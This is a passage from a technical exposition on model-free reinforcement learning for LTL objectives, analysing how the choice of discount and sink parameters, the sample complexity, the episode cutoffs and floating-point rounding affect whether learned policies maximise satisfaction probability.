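The left-hand condition limits the credit that failing runs can collect, and the right-hand one limits the penalty on runs that succeed slowly. A user would have to satisfy the left-hand condition first, because γ_B appears in both. With d_min = 0.1, k′ = 100 and m = 1,000, the left-hand condition requires γ_B above 0.9995. The right-hand one then requires 1 − γ below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is an effective horizon of at least about 40 million steps. The horizon grows as 4mk′/d_min², so halving d_min, the smallest difference between policies, quadruples it.

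Every quantity in these conditions depends on the transition probabilities. The gap and d_min are differences between satisfaction probabilities, and f_max, k, k′ and m are expectations over runs. Computing any of them exactly requires a model, which a model-free learner doesn't have. A user who had the model could instead find the optimal policy by linear programming. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes this dependence as the main drawback of the sink construction and notes that the two-discount scheme shares it. The paper adds that, in practice, people set the parameter to a large default value.

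### A default value that fails

A small example shows what can go wrong with a default. The agent chooses once, between two actions.

- Action b leads to an accepting component with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end with no accepting transitions.
- Action a leads to a leaky state in which every transition is accepting. At each step the run leaves this state with probability p. After leaving, it reaches an accepting component with probability 0.8 and the dead end otherwise.

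One can think of a as a machine that works well until it breaks down, which happens at rate p, and a repair then succeeds with probability 0.8. For every p above zero, every run eventually leaves the leaky state, so a satisfies the objective with probability 0.8 and b is the right choice.

Under the sink construction, one of three things happens at each step in the leaky state. The run moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, leaves for the repair with probability ζp, or stays where it is. Staying changes nothing, so the probability of leaving before reaching the sink is

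q = ζp / (1 − ζ + ζp).

A run that reaches the sink first counts as a full success, although a fifth of such runs would have failed later. The score of a is therefore 1 − 0.2q, while the score of b is 0.9 at every ζ. The surrogate ranks a above b when q is below one half, which means ζp < 1 − ζ, or

ζ < 1/(1 + p).

For p = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.9901:

| ζ | Probability q of leaving before the sink | Score of a | Margin for b |
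|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.9005 | −0.0005 |
| 0.995 | 0.666 | 0.867 | 0.033 |
| 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.082 |
| limit as ζ → 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

At ζ = 0.99 the wrong action has the higher surrogate value, by 0.0005. A ζ just above the threshold would not help much either, because a learner has only estimates of these values. At ζ = 0.995 the margin is a third of its true size, and errors of 0.017 in opposite directions in the two estimates are enough to reverse the ranking.

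The general condition is stricter than necessary here. With a gap of 0.1 and f_max = 1/p = 100, it requires ζ above 0.999. Only failing runs can receive undeserved credit, so it is enough to count accepting transitions on those runs, which lowers f to 20 and the bound on ζ to 0.995. Both bounds are safe, but computing either requires p.

No fixed ζ is high enough for every p. A value of 0.999 fails when p is below 1/999, and 0.99999 fails when p is below 1/99,999. The same calculation holds for γ_B in the two-discount scheme, apart from a negligible effect of γ, because every state the run visits before leaving is accepting. So γ_B = 0.99, which Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments, leads to the wrong action whenever p is below 1/99.

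Shao's proposed reward bound, U = 1/C, fails in this example for every p. A failing run makes an average of 1/p accepting visits before it gets stuck, so C = 1/p and U = p. With a single reward level, this gives ζ = 1 − p, which is always below 1/(1 + p) because (1 − p)(1 + p) is less than one.

As p shrinks, the threshold rises towards one, but at p = 0 it disappears. The run then never leaves the leaky state, so a satisfies the objective with certainty and every ζ correctly ranks it first. A learner can't easily tell a small p from p = 0. If p is one in a million, a learner that takes a thousand steps in the leaky state will see no departure 99.9% of the time. Its data will then look exactly as they would at p = 0, even though the correct action is b and the threshold is 0.999999.

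### Twenty heads in a row

The threshold can be extreme even when every transition in the system has a probability far above one in a million, because probabilities multiply along a path.

A variant of the example replaces only the leaky state, using 20 states that count consecutive heads of a fair coin. Each toss is an accepting transition. Heads raises the count by one, tails resets it to zero, and the run leaves these states after 20 heads in a row. The product has 23 states, and every transition has probability at least 0.1.

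Twenty heads in a row take 2²¹ − 2 tosses on average, about 2.1 million. The waiting time is close to geometric, so the probability of leaving before the sink is approximately

q ≈ 1 / (1 + 2²¹ (1 − ζ)).

As before, b wins only if q is above one half, which requires 1 − ζ to be below 2⁻²¹, or roughly 5 in 10 million. Each further head halves this limit. With 30 heads and 33 states, 1 − ζ must be below about 5 in 10 billion. A lower limit on the individual probabilities therefore bounds the threshold only when combined with the number of states, and the bound on 1 − ζ shrinks exponentially as that number grows.

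### When slow success loses

Besides giving too much credit to failing runs, the surrogate can give too little to successful ones if it discounts non-accepting steps. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) explains its choice of two parameters by these two errors: the reward bound U must limit what a run earns on its way to a rejecting component, and γ must limit how much a run loses while passing through non-accepting states. Its theorem has the same existence-only form as the one in Shao's thesis.

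Suppose γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, and one policy is certain to satisfy the objective but visits an accepting state only once every 1,000 steps, like a robot that must keep returning to a distant charger. By the earlier formula for cycles, its surrogate value at the accepting state is about 0.50. A second policy gets stuck immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays in accepting states forever. Its value is about 0.60, so the learner chooses it over the policy that is certain to succeed.

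The slow policy would have the higher return at this γ_B only if 1 − γ were below about 6.8 in a million. The value used, 10 in a million, is too large by less than a factor of two, but a user who doesn't know the cycle length cannot tell that it is too large.

Raising γ_B, the obvious fix for the leaky state, makes this error worse. It reduces undeserved credit, but it also spreads the reward over more visits, so a run has to go through more of the discounted steps between visits to collect it.

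| γ_B | γ | Margin for b in the leaky example, p = 0.01 | Value of the certain but slow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | −0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.082 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999999 | 0.082 | 0.91 |

Changing from the top row's settings to the middle row's fixes the leaky example but cuts the value of the slow policy from 0.50 to 0.09. Getting both right at γ_B = 0.999 requires an effective horizon of at least 1.5 million steps. Someone who tunes γ_B alone and tests the result on a task without long cycles would see only the improvement. A longer horizon also increases training time, which is a reason not to set both parameters as high as the computer's arithmetic allows.

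### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

These failures all belong to particular reward schemes, but Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward can remove the need for a threshold if the environment is left unchanged.

They consider translations that receive the states, actions, labels and specification, but not the transition probabilities. Each translation returns a discount factor and a reward machine, which is a reward function with a finite memory of the run so far. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. They show that no translation preserves optimality, even for the simple objective "eventually reach the goal".

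The counterexample has a direct action and a slow action. The direct action reaches the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise ends in failure. The slow action leads to a waiting state, where the agent stays with probability p₃ at each step and otherwise moves to the goal. Suppose the reward machine and γ are already fixed, with rewards between 0 and 1.

1. Set p₁ and p₃ to one. The direct action always reaches the goal and the slow action waits forever. To rank these correctly, the reward for the direct run must exceed the reward for the waiting run by some margin ε above zero.
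2. Everything that happens after t steps contributes at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to the total. Choose t so large that this is at most ε/2.
3. Lower p₃ to just below one, so that the agent is still almost certain to be waiting after t steps. The reward for the slow action then barely changes. Lower p₁ to just below one as well, by so little that the direct action keeps its lead.

The direct action now earns more reward but reaches the goal only with probability p₁, while the slow action reaches it with probability 1.

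The robot faces the same conflict between its short and slow paths, but here the numbers are chosen after the reward. A larger γ only makes t larger. For a reward of one point for each step at the goal, γ = 0.99999 and p₁ = 0.99, the slow action has the lower expected discounted return if its chance of reaching the goal is below about one in a thousand per step. More memory doesn't help either, because the proof doesn't rely on the memory being finite and also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues add that a small modification gives the same result for safety objectives, which require the agent to avoid something forever.

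The impossibility theorem is compatible with the threshold theorems because every environment can have a good enough parameter even if no single parameter works for all environments. A user who relies on a default value fixes the parameter before considering the environment, so the impossibility theorem applies, and the default will fail in some environments.

The theorem does not apply to some constructions, such as the sink, because they change the environment. With the sink, the software tosses its own coin at each accepting transition, which it can do without knowing any transition probability. Alur and colleagues define a general class of such changes, in which each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old one. The known constructions in this class are families with one member for each value of ζ or γ, and the right member depends on the unknown probabilities. In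 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether a single construction could work for every environment.

For safety objectives, they did rule out any single construction in their class that uses discounted rewards and preserves near-optimality in every environment. With this stronger property, any policy that is nearly optimal for the surrogate would also be nearly optimal for the specification. This matters in practice because a learner usually finds only a nearly optimal policy for the surrogate. The result holds because a policy that is optimal for a discounted reward remains close to optimal if the transition probabilities change slightly. A policy that is optimal for a safety objective can have satisfaction probability zero after such a change, however small it is.

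Average reward avoids part of the problem because it doesn't discount late rewards. Alur and colleagues gave a simple average-reward translation for reachability and safety. They also showed that no reward machine that reads only the labels can work for "p holds infinitely often", and left open whether one that also reads states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) presents an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards for all omega-regular objectives. But its algorithm solves the average-reward problem through a series of discounted problems with γ rising towards one, so it doesn't need a single correct γ.

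### Bounds on the Blackwell discount factor

Related work on ordinary MDPs with fixed rewards gives explicit formulas for how close to one the discount factor must be. Blackwell showed in 1962 that such an MDP has policies that remain optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to one. The Blackwell discount factor is the threshold above which every discount-optimal policy has this property. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) named this threshold and derived a general upper bound on it in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For any discount factor above that bound, a discount-optimal policy also maximises average reward, regardless of how the states connect.

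The bounds come from polynomials in the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to zero when γ is close to one. If the rewards are integers and the transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, the difference between the values of two policies has the same sign as a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients. Which of the two policies is better can change only at a root of that polynomial. Let H be the largest absolute value of the coefficients. No positive root lies below 1/(2H), because the lowest nonzero coefficient is at least 1 in absolute value and the remaining terms are too small to cancel it. A bound on H therefore gives a bound on the threshold.

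Later work sharpened the bound. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, compare only policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the degree of the polynomials and makes their coefficients much smaller. For n states, integer rewards of size at most W, and a common denominator M, they show that

1/ρ ≤ 4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)

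at the Blackwell threshold, where C is the binomial coefficient. The left-hand side is one less than the effective horizon.

The robot's product MDP has nine states, its probabilities are multiples of 1/10, and the one-point rule gives W = 1. The formula guarantees the right ranking for horizons above about 100 billion steps, but the ranking actually switches at 36. For an 80-state product like the one in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments, where the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁰³ steps. An earlier bound that Allamigeon and colleagues quote for comparison gives about 10²³⁶, and both numbers are too large to be useful for training.

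A better proof could not improve the formula much in general, because Allamigeon and colleagues construct an MDP in which 1/ρ is at least (2W − 1)Mⁿ⁻¹. Only the binomial factor remains in doubt. In their MDP, the agent can rest with zero reward or take a negative reward to start along a chain. Each step of the chain succeeds with probability 1/M and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. At the end of the chain, the agent receives a small positive reward at every step forever. When M = 2, reaching the end is again the problem of getting many heads in a row.

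Even a perfect bound of this kind would not determine ζ, because it applies to fixed rewards and transition probabilities. In the sink construction, ζ changes the transition probabilities, and in the two-discount scheme, γ_B changes both the rewards and the discount at accepting states. The bound does apply if the user fixes the reward at one point per accepting transition, but the objective is then wrong. Above the Blackwell discount factor, the learner maximises average reward, which favours the risky strategy in the second Rabin counterexample.

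The user could also fix ζ first and apply the bound to γ alone. This guarantees a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the sink at that ζ. In the leaky example with ζ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, that policy still chooses action a. The bound also gets worse as ζ rises. Setting ζ to 0.999 multiplies the common denominator by 1,000 and therefore the bound by 1,000ⁿ⁻¹.

If M is known, an elementary argument does give a threshold for ζ itself. Take a product with N states. By Cramer's rule, each satisfaction probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most Mᴺ, so two different ones are at least M⁻²ᴺ apart. The same rule bounds the expected number of steps before a run settles by N · Mᴺ, which is also a bound on f_max. The condition on ζ from the start of this section therefore holds whenever

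1 − ζ < 1 / (N · M³ᴺ).

For 80 states and M = 10, this is about 10⁻²⁴². So knowing M is enough, in principle, to choose ζ in advance. Some such knowledge is necessary, because in the leaky example no ζ works for every p.

Estimating M from data doesn't avoid this problem. Allamigeon and colleagues point out that a common denominator arises naturally when the transition probabilities are observed frequencies. But that denominator belongs to the estimated model, whose threshold may be far from the true one. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, stress that the Blackwell threshold is a discontinuous function of the MDP. In their example, one policy has an average reward of 2 and a second has 2 + θ, but the first does better at the beginning. For a small positive θ, the second overtakes the first only at a horizon of order 1/θ, so the threshold approaches one as θ shrinks.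 At θ = 0 the first policy is better, and the threshold drops back. The threshold for the leaky state jumps in the same way at p = 0.

Boone and Tuynman's algorithm avoids the threshold by treating nearly equal policies as tied and shrinking its tolerance as data accumulate. Its probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero. However, it estimates the transition probabilities, so it isn't model-free, and it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A product MDP with permanent failure states, like the robot's, violates that assumption.

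### When the threshold doesn't matter

If some policy satisfies the objective with probability one, every ζ works for the sink construction. If b always succeeded in the leaky example, its score would be 1, and the score of a would be 1 − 0.2q, which is lower at every ζ. Whether such a policy exists depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so an engineer who knows the possible transitions can check the condition with a graph algorithm before training.

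Even with this exception, b's margin over a is only 0.002 at ζ = 0.5 and p = 0.01, so a learner with rough estimates may still choose a, as happened to Hahn and colleagues' learner at low ζ in their two-chain environment. The exception also requires b to succeed with probability exactly one. If b succeeds with probability 0.999999, a again has the higher value at ζ = 0.99 once p is below about 5 in 100 million. Nor does the exception extend to γ. The policy with one accepting state per 1,000 steps satisfies the objective with certainty but still has a lower value than one that satisfies it with probability 0.6.

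When no policy can satisfy the objective with certainty, the user can sometimes still bound the loss in satisfaction probability without knowing the gap. The surrogate optimum loses at most (1 − ζ) f, and the structure of the product sometimes limits f. The robot's product has one transient accepting transition, which a run can take only once, so f is at most 1 whatever the transition probabilities are. At ζ = 0.99, the exact surrogate optimum is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible policy, even if the slow path is removed from the task. If a run can go around a loop of accepting transitions many times before leaving it, the structure gives no such limit, and the user has to know something about how often that happens.

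## Training with a discount factor near one

A user who can't calculate the threshold may set γ very high. The surrogate optimum is then more likely to be the right policy, but the learner still has to find it from a finite number of samples, which gets harder as γ approaches one.

### Two limits in a fixed order

For Q-learning to converge at a fixed γ below one, the learner must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates α₁, α₂, … applied to each pair must satisfy

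Σ αₜ = ∞ and Σ αₜ² < ∞.

The infinite sum of the step sizes lets the learner move any distance from its starting values, and the finite sum of their squares makes the sampling noise average out. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state, then also becomes optimal in the limit.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, verified a convergence proof for Q-learning in the proof checker Lean, partly because some published convergence proofs in reinforcement learning had turned out to be wrong. Many earlier proofs give each state-action pair its own learning-rate schedule, which advances only when the learner visits that pair. Practitioners usually use a single schedule that advances at every step, so a convergence proof must also show that the rates applied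 to each pair still sum to infinity. In a product MDP they may not, because once the robot has touched the hazard, it stays in the failed states forever and the product state (dock, waiting) gets no more updates. Training therefore has to restart the robot repeatedly.

Even when both conditions hold, convergence can be too slow to be useful. Suppose a failed state loops to itself with zero reward, and its value starts at 1 instead of the correct 0. With the textbook learning rate 1/t, update number t multiplies the value by 1 − (1 − γ)/t, so after T updates the value is roughly T^−(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, it is still about 0.87 after a million updates, and halving it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ updates. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) lists a 2003 bound by Even-Dar and Mansour for this learning rate that contains the same factor, 2^(1/(1−γ)). The learning rate 1/(1 + (1 −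 γ)t) also satisfies the conditions of the convergence theorem, but with it the value after T updates is exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)T), which reaches one half after 100 updates at γ = 0.99.

The guarantee for the specification holds in the limit as the number of updates goes to infinity with the discount factor γ fixed, and then as γ goes to one. The second limit comes from the limit theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues.

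Taking the limits in the opposite order gives a different result. Suppose the table starts at zero and the number of updates T stays fixed while γ_B and γ approach one. An accepting visit gives a reward of 1 − γ_B, and one update can raise the largest entry by at most that much. So no entry can exceed T(1 − γ_B), which goes to zero as γ_B goes to one. With a million updates and 1 − γ_B equal to 10⁻⁹, every entry is at most 0.001, even in an environment where every policy succeeds.

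An actual run has a finite T and a γ below one, and neither limit theorem bounds how far the run's table is from the satisfaction probabilities.

### Why γ can't be exactly one

Setting γ = 1 would remove the penalty on slow success, but Q-learning's convergence relies on a contraction. Applying the exact, noise-free update to two different Q-tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the update brings all tables together, so only one table can satisfy the Bellman equation, which states that the update leaves the table unchanged. With γ = 1 outside the accepting states, differences there no longer have to shrink.

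Two states are enough to show the consequence. In the accepting state "work", the agent can continue, which keeps it there, or quit, which leads to the state "dead". From "dead" there is no way out. With γ = 1, the Bellman equations are

V(dead) = V(dead),
V(work) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B · max(V(work), V(dead)).

The first equation holds for any value of V(dead), as it does for the robot's failed states. If V(dead) = 0, then V(work) = 1 and continuing correctly looks better than quitting. If V(dead) = 2 and γ_B = 0.99, then V(work) = 1.99 and quitting looks better.

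Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, give a similar example with three states. They wrote the paper because several later works, including Voloshin and colleagues' work on eventual discounting, had adopted the two-discount reward while allowing γ = 1. They prove that, for a fixed policy, the true value is the only solution of the Bellman equation if γ is below one. If γ = 1, this still holds provided that the value is zero in every rejecting recurrent class.

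The proof uses only the run's visits to accepting states. The value is discounted by γ_B between consecutive visits, which restores the contraction and makes the values at accepting states unique. These values determine the values of all other states.

A model-free learner can't identify the states in rejecting classes in advance, but it can initialize the whole value table to zero. If these dead ends start at c instead, a policy that would score p scores p + (1 − p)c. For c below 1, this preserves the ranking of policies but multiplies every difference between them by 1 − c. At c = 1 all policies tie, and above 1 the ranking reverses. Random starting values are worse, because they can make one dead end look better than another. A user can test for the problem by training twice from different starting tables and comparing the values of the dead ends.

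Starting at zero does make the exact calculation converge. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove this for a fixed policy with known transition probabilities. Let ε be the smallest nonzero transition probability and n the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes. With γ = 1, every n + 1 sweeps through the table multiply the error by at most

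1 − (1 − γ_B) εⁿ.

The contraction comes from the discount at accepting states, which all n of these states can reach within n steps. But the bound can be very weak. For γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and n = 10, it guarantees that the error shrinks by a factor of e only after about 10¹³ sweeps, compared with 100,000 at γ = 0.99999. The theorem also doesn't cover Q-learning, which works from samples and takes a maximum over actions.

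Even the correct values may not identify a good policy when γ = 1. Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe a product with one state and two actions, an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop. Both actions have value 1 because an agent that takes the non-accepting loop now can still succeed later, but an agent that always takes it fails. Their tool, Mungojerrie, therefore chooses at random among all actions it finds to be maximal. This works in the example because the agent takes the accepting loop infinitely often.

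Under the two-discount scheme, the accepting loop has value 1 and idling has value γ, so a γ below one breaks the tie between them. The gap is 1 − γ, which is only 0.00001 at γ = 0.99999 and shrinks further as γ rises.

### What a higher γ costs in samples

Researchers now have quite precise finite-sample bounds for ordinary discounted rewards. Most of these bounds assume a generative model, a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. A robot in a building has no such simulator and has to reach a state before it can try an action there.

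In November 2026, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled how many samples the plug-in approach needs. It draws the same number of samples from every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated MDP. It is model-based, so it isn't an option for a strictly model-free learner, but it is a useful standard of comparison. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, about

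37² · SA · log(16SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the optimal discounted value with probability at least 1 − δ. They also proved that no method that fixes its sample counts in advance can do better in general by more than a constant factor.

The cubic dependence on the horizon comes partly from the scale on which error is measured. Discounted values in this setting go up to 1/(1 − γ), while satisfaction probabilities go up to 1. An error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore corresponds to ε = 0.05/(1 − γ), and substituting this into the formula leaves a sample count proportional to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99999, ε is 5,000. Zurek and Chen's bound covers errors that large, but several earlier bounds don't. One of them holds only for ε up to the square root of the horizon, about 316.

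Q-learning needs more. Li and colleagues showed that, up to logarithmic factors, it takes

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples to bring every entry of the table within ε of its true value. They also constructed an MDP with four states and two actions in which Q-learning can't beat this dependence on γ and ε. The additional factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from overestimation: the maximum of several noisy estimates is on average higher than the maximum of the true values. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the factor disappears.

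Their upper bound holds for ε below 1, which means an error below 1 − γ when values are scaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the approximate number of samples per state-action pair, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The third column extends the Q-learning formula to an error of 0.05, which is beyond the range of the proof. The last column uses the largest error that the proof covers.

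| γ | Plug-in, scaled error 0.05 | Q-learning, formula extended to 0.05 | Q-learning, scaled error 1 − γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 × 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 0.999 | 4 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 0.99999 | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹² | 10²⁰ |

Li and colleagues mention a variance-reduced variant of Q-learning that attains the cubic rate for ε below 1. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that it is still an open question whether any model-free method can keep its memory advantage and match the plug-in approach at every accuracy.

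Their monograph also gives the bound for a learner without a simulator, which follows a fixed exploration policy along one long run. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

steps. Here μ_min is the long-run share of steps that the learner spends on the pair it visits least, and t_mix is roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters. The robot's product has 18 state-action pairs, so μ_min is at most 1/18. Without restarts it is 0, because the exploring robot eventually fails and never leaves the failed states. With restarts it is positive, but it depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the user can't calculate the bound in advance.

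All these bounds assume one discount factor, but the two-discount scheme can be rewritten to fit them. At each accepting state, the software ends the run with probability 1 − γ_B/γ, and it discounts every step by γ. A step from an accepting state then has a total discount of (γ_B/γ) · γ = γ_B. The nonzero rewards are all 1 − γ_B, so dividing by that number gives rewards of 0 and 1. An error of 0.01 in the original values becomes ε = 0.01/(1 − γ_B).

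Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, which makes ε exactly 1. The plug-in formula then gives about 10¹⁵ samples per pair and the Q-learning formula about 10²⁰. These figures are probably too high even as worst cases, since the general proofs allow for values up to 1/(1 − γ) and here the values never exceed 1/(1 − γ_B). In the first experiment, Bozkurt and colleagues trained for at most 10 million steps on an 80-state product and found an optimal policy. Their grid world was evidently much easier than the worst case, but the theorems can't be used to tell that beforehand.

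The Q-learning bound also concerns the table's entries, and a small error in them can ruin the policy. In Hahn and colleagues' one-state product at γ = 0.99999, the correct entries are 1 and 0.99999. If the first estimate is too low and the second too high, each by slightly more than 0.000005, the greedy agent idles forever and its satisfaction probability drops from 1 to 0. A horizon ten times longer makes this tolerance ten times smaller, which multiplies the required samples by another hundred.

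### The "deferred" experiment

The gap in the one-state example is small because γ is high. A low ζ can also make the gap too small to detect, as it did in the 2018 two-chain environment, which Hahn and colleagues call "deferred".

The model has 41 states and a single decision. Action a leads into the chain of accepting transitions that ends in a rejecting component, so strategy a satisfies the objective with probability 0. Action b leads into the chain that ends in an accepting component, so strategy b satisfies the objective with probability 1.

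Hahn and colleagues trained a Q-learner at a range of values of ζ, each time for 20,000 episodes of length 80, and averaged five runs per value. They recorded the learner's estimate for a and then ran a model checker, using the true transition probabilities, to calculate how often the learned strategy satisfies the objective.

The satisfaction probability was 0.5 at low ζ, where the tool mixed the two actions, and jumped to 1 once the learner could distinguish their values. Mixing is harmless when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, but here it chooses only once. After the jump, the estimate for action a kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999, while the estimate for action b was 1 throughout.

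The size of the gap between the two strategies' scores explains the jump. If the chain has 20 accepting transitions, which fits the 41 states, a run on it avoids the sink with probability ζ²⁰. Strategy b reaches the sink with probability 1, so the gap is also ζ²⁰.

| ζ | Gap between b and a | Expected runs, out of 20,000 on a, that avoid the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 16 |
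| 0.8 | 0.012 | 231 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 2,432 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 16,358 |

At ζ = 0.5, even a learner that chose a in all 20,000 episodes would have only about a 2% chance of getting through the chain even once. In the other 98% of cases, every run it follows to the end reaches the sink, as with b. Hahn and colleagues conclude that a high ζ may be necessary in practice even where the theorem allows any value.

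Theoretical work on Q-learning also finds that small gaps slow learning. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) bounds Q-learning's regret, which is the total reward lost during training compared with an optimal policy. With Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions with higher estimated values, the bound depends on the gap. If the gap is large, the bound grows more slowly than the number of steps N, so the average loss per step goes to zero. If the gap is small, the bound can grow almost in proportion to N. A modified exploration rule has a bound of about N^(9/10) whatever the gap. The corresponding bound on average loss per step is about N^(−1/10), so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps.

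### Late rewards and short episodes

Raising ζ separates the strategies in the deferred model, but it also delays the reward. In an episode of 80 steps at ζ = 0.9999, the chance of reaching the sink is at most 0.8%, so at least 99 in 100 episodes bring no reward. In their note on reward shaping, Hahn and colleagues say that this delay requires long episodes. The learning curve stays at zero for a long time, and for longer at higher ζ.

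Giving a reward at every accepting transition removes the wait, but the values still rise slowly. If a state has an accepting loop, its value should be 1. Starting from 0, each update with learning rate α reduces the remaining error by a factor of 1 − α(1 − γ_B). At γ_B = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the value reaches 63% of its target after 1,000 updates. At α = 0.001, the final rate in Bozkurt and colleagues' schedule, this takes 100,000 updates. At γ_B = 0.99999 and the same α, it takes 100 million. A sign of this problem is that a state certain to succeed has a value well below 1 that is still rising when training stops.

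Episodes are usually much shorter than the effective horizon. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ = 0.99999, an effective horizon of 100,000 steps, but ended episodes after 100 steps in one experiment and 1,000 in the other. Ending episodes early need not bias the values, because the Q-learning update adds the estimated value of the next state, which covers the rewards after the cutoff. Their published update rule always includes this estimate.

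Many software libraries, however, let the programmer mark the last step of an episode as a true ending, after which nothing has value. If the robot sits at the dock for whole episodes of L steps, one update in L then has no future value. The learned value settles around

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B(1 − 1/L))

instead of 1. For L = 100 this is 0.50 at γ_B = 0.99, 0.09 at 0.999 and 0.01 at 0.9999. The time limit acts roughly like an extra discount factor of 1 − 1/L at every step. The user has set γ = 0.99999, but the learner behaves as if it were about 0.99, and policies that succeed slowly lose. One can recognise the mistake by raising γ_B or lengthening the episodes: the value of a state that is certain to succeed falls in one case and rises in the other.

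States that no episode reaches keep their initial values, even if the cutoff is handled correctly. If every episode starts at the same place and ends after 1,000 steps, this happens to any state more than 1,000 steps away. Bozkurt and colleagues avoided the problem in their first experiment by starting episodes in random states, but in their second the robot always started at its charger. Counting visits to each state-action pair shows whether training missed any states, and a policy that changes when episodes get longer also suggests that it did.

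### Rounding near one

Many programs, especially those that use neural networks, store numbers in single precision. Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Rounding therefore lowers a γ of 0.9999999 slightly, which shortens the horizon from 10 million steps to 8.4 million. If 1 − γ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, γ rounds to exactly 1. This would happen in the earlier example, where the sufficient condition required 1 − γ to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The program would then run without a contraction, and failed states would keep their initial values.

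Updates can vanish at less extreme settings. With γ = 0.99999, α = 0.001 and a failed state whose value starts at 1, the first update should lower the value by 10⁻⁸. That is less than half the distance to the next number the computer can represent, so the result is rounded back to 1, as it is after every later update.

Values can also stop rising too early. With γ_B = 0.99999 and α = 0.001, the value of an accepting loop should climb from 0 to 1. In single precision it stops at about 0.25, where the spacing between representable numbers doubles and the next increment is too small to change the value. The curve is then flat, which looks like convergence. Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't help, because the spacing grows in proportion to the values.

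If the values change when the same run is repeated in double precision, rounding is the likely cause. Double precision reduces the spacing between representable numbers just below 1 to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is fine enough for the parameter values in published experiments but far too coarse for the guaranteed threshold of the 80-state product, where 1 − ζ is about 10⁻²⁴². A program could store 1 − ζ directly, since double precision can represent numbers that small, but adding a reward of that size to a value near 1 would leave the value unchanged.

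## Judging what a finite training run has shown

A training run can avoid all of these faults and still leave its user unsure how good the policy is. Suppose the table has stopped changing, double precision gives the same values, and every state-action pair has thousands of visits. Even then, for most specifications, no learner can establish from samples alone, with at most a 10% chance of being wrong, that the policy's satisfaction probability is within 0.05 of the best possible.

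### The formal definition

Yang and colleagues define the finite-sample guarantee broadly enough to cover any way of collecting data. Their learner consists of a sampling rule, which uses all earlier samples to pick the next state and action to try, and a learning rule, which turns the collected transitions into a policy. The definition covers learners with a generative model and learners without one, which may restart from the beginning.

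Write a(π) for the satisfaction probability of a policy π and a\* for the best possible one. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) for a specification if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, there is a number N such that the policy π it learns from N samples satisfies

P( a(π) ≥ a\* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the random samples. N may depend on ε, δ, the specification, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the same N must work for every finite MDP of that size. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but their impossibility proof doesn't need this condition.

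### Which specifications are learnable

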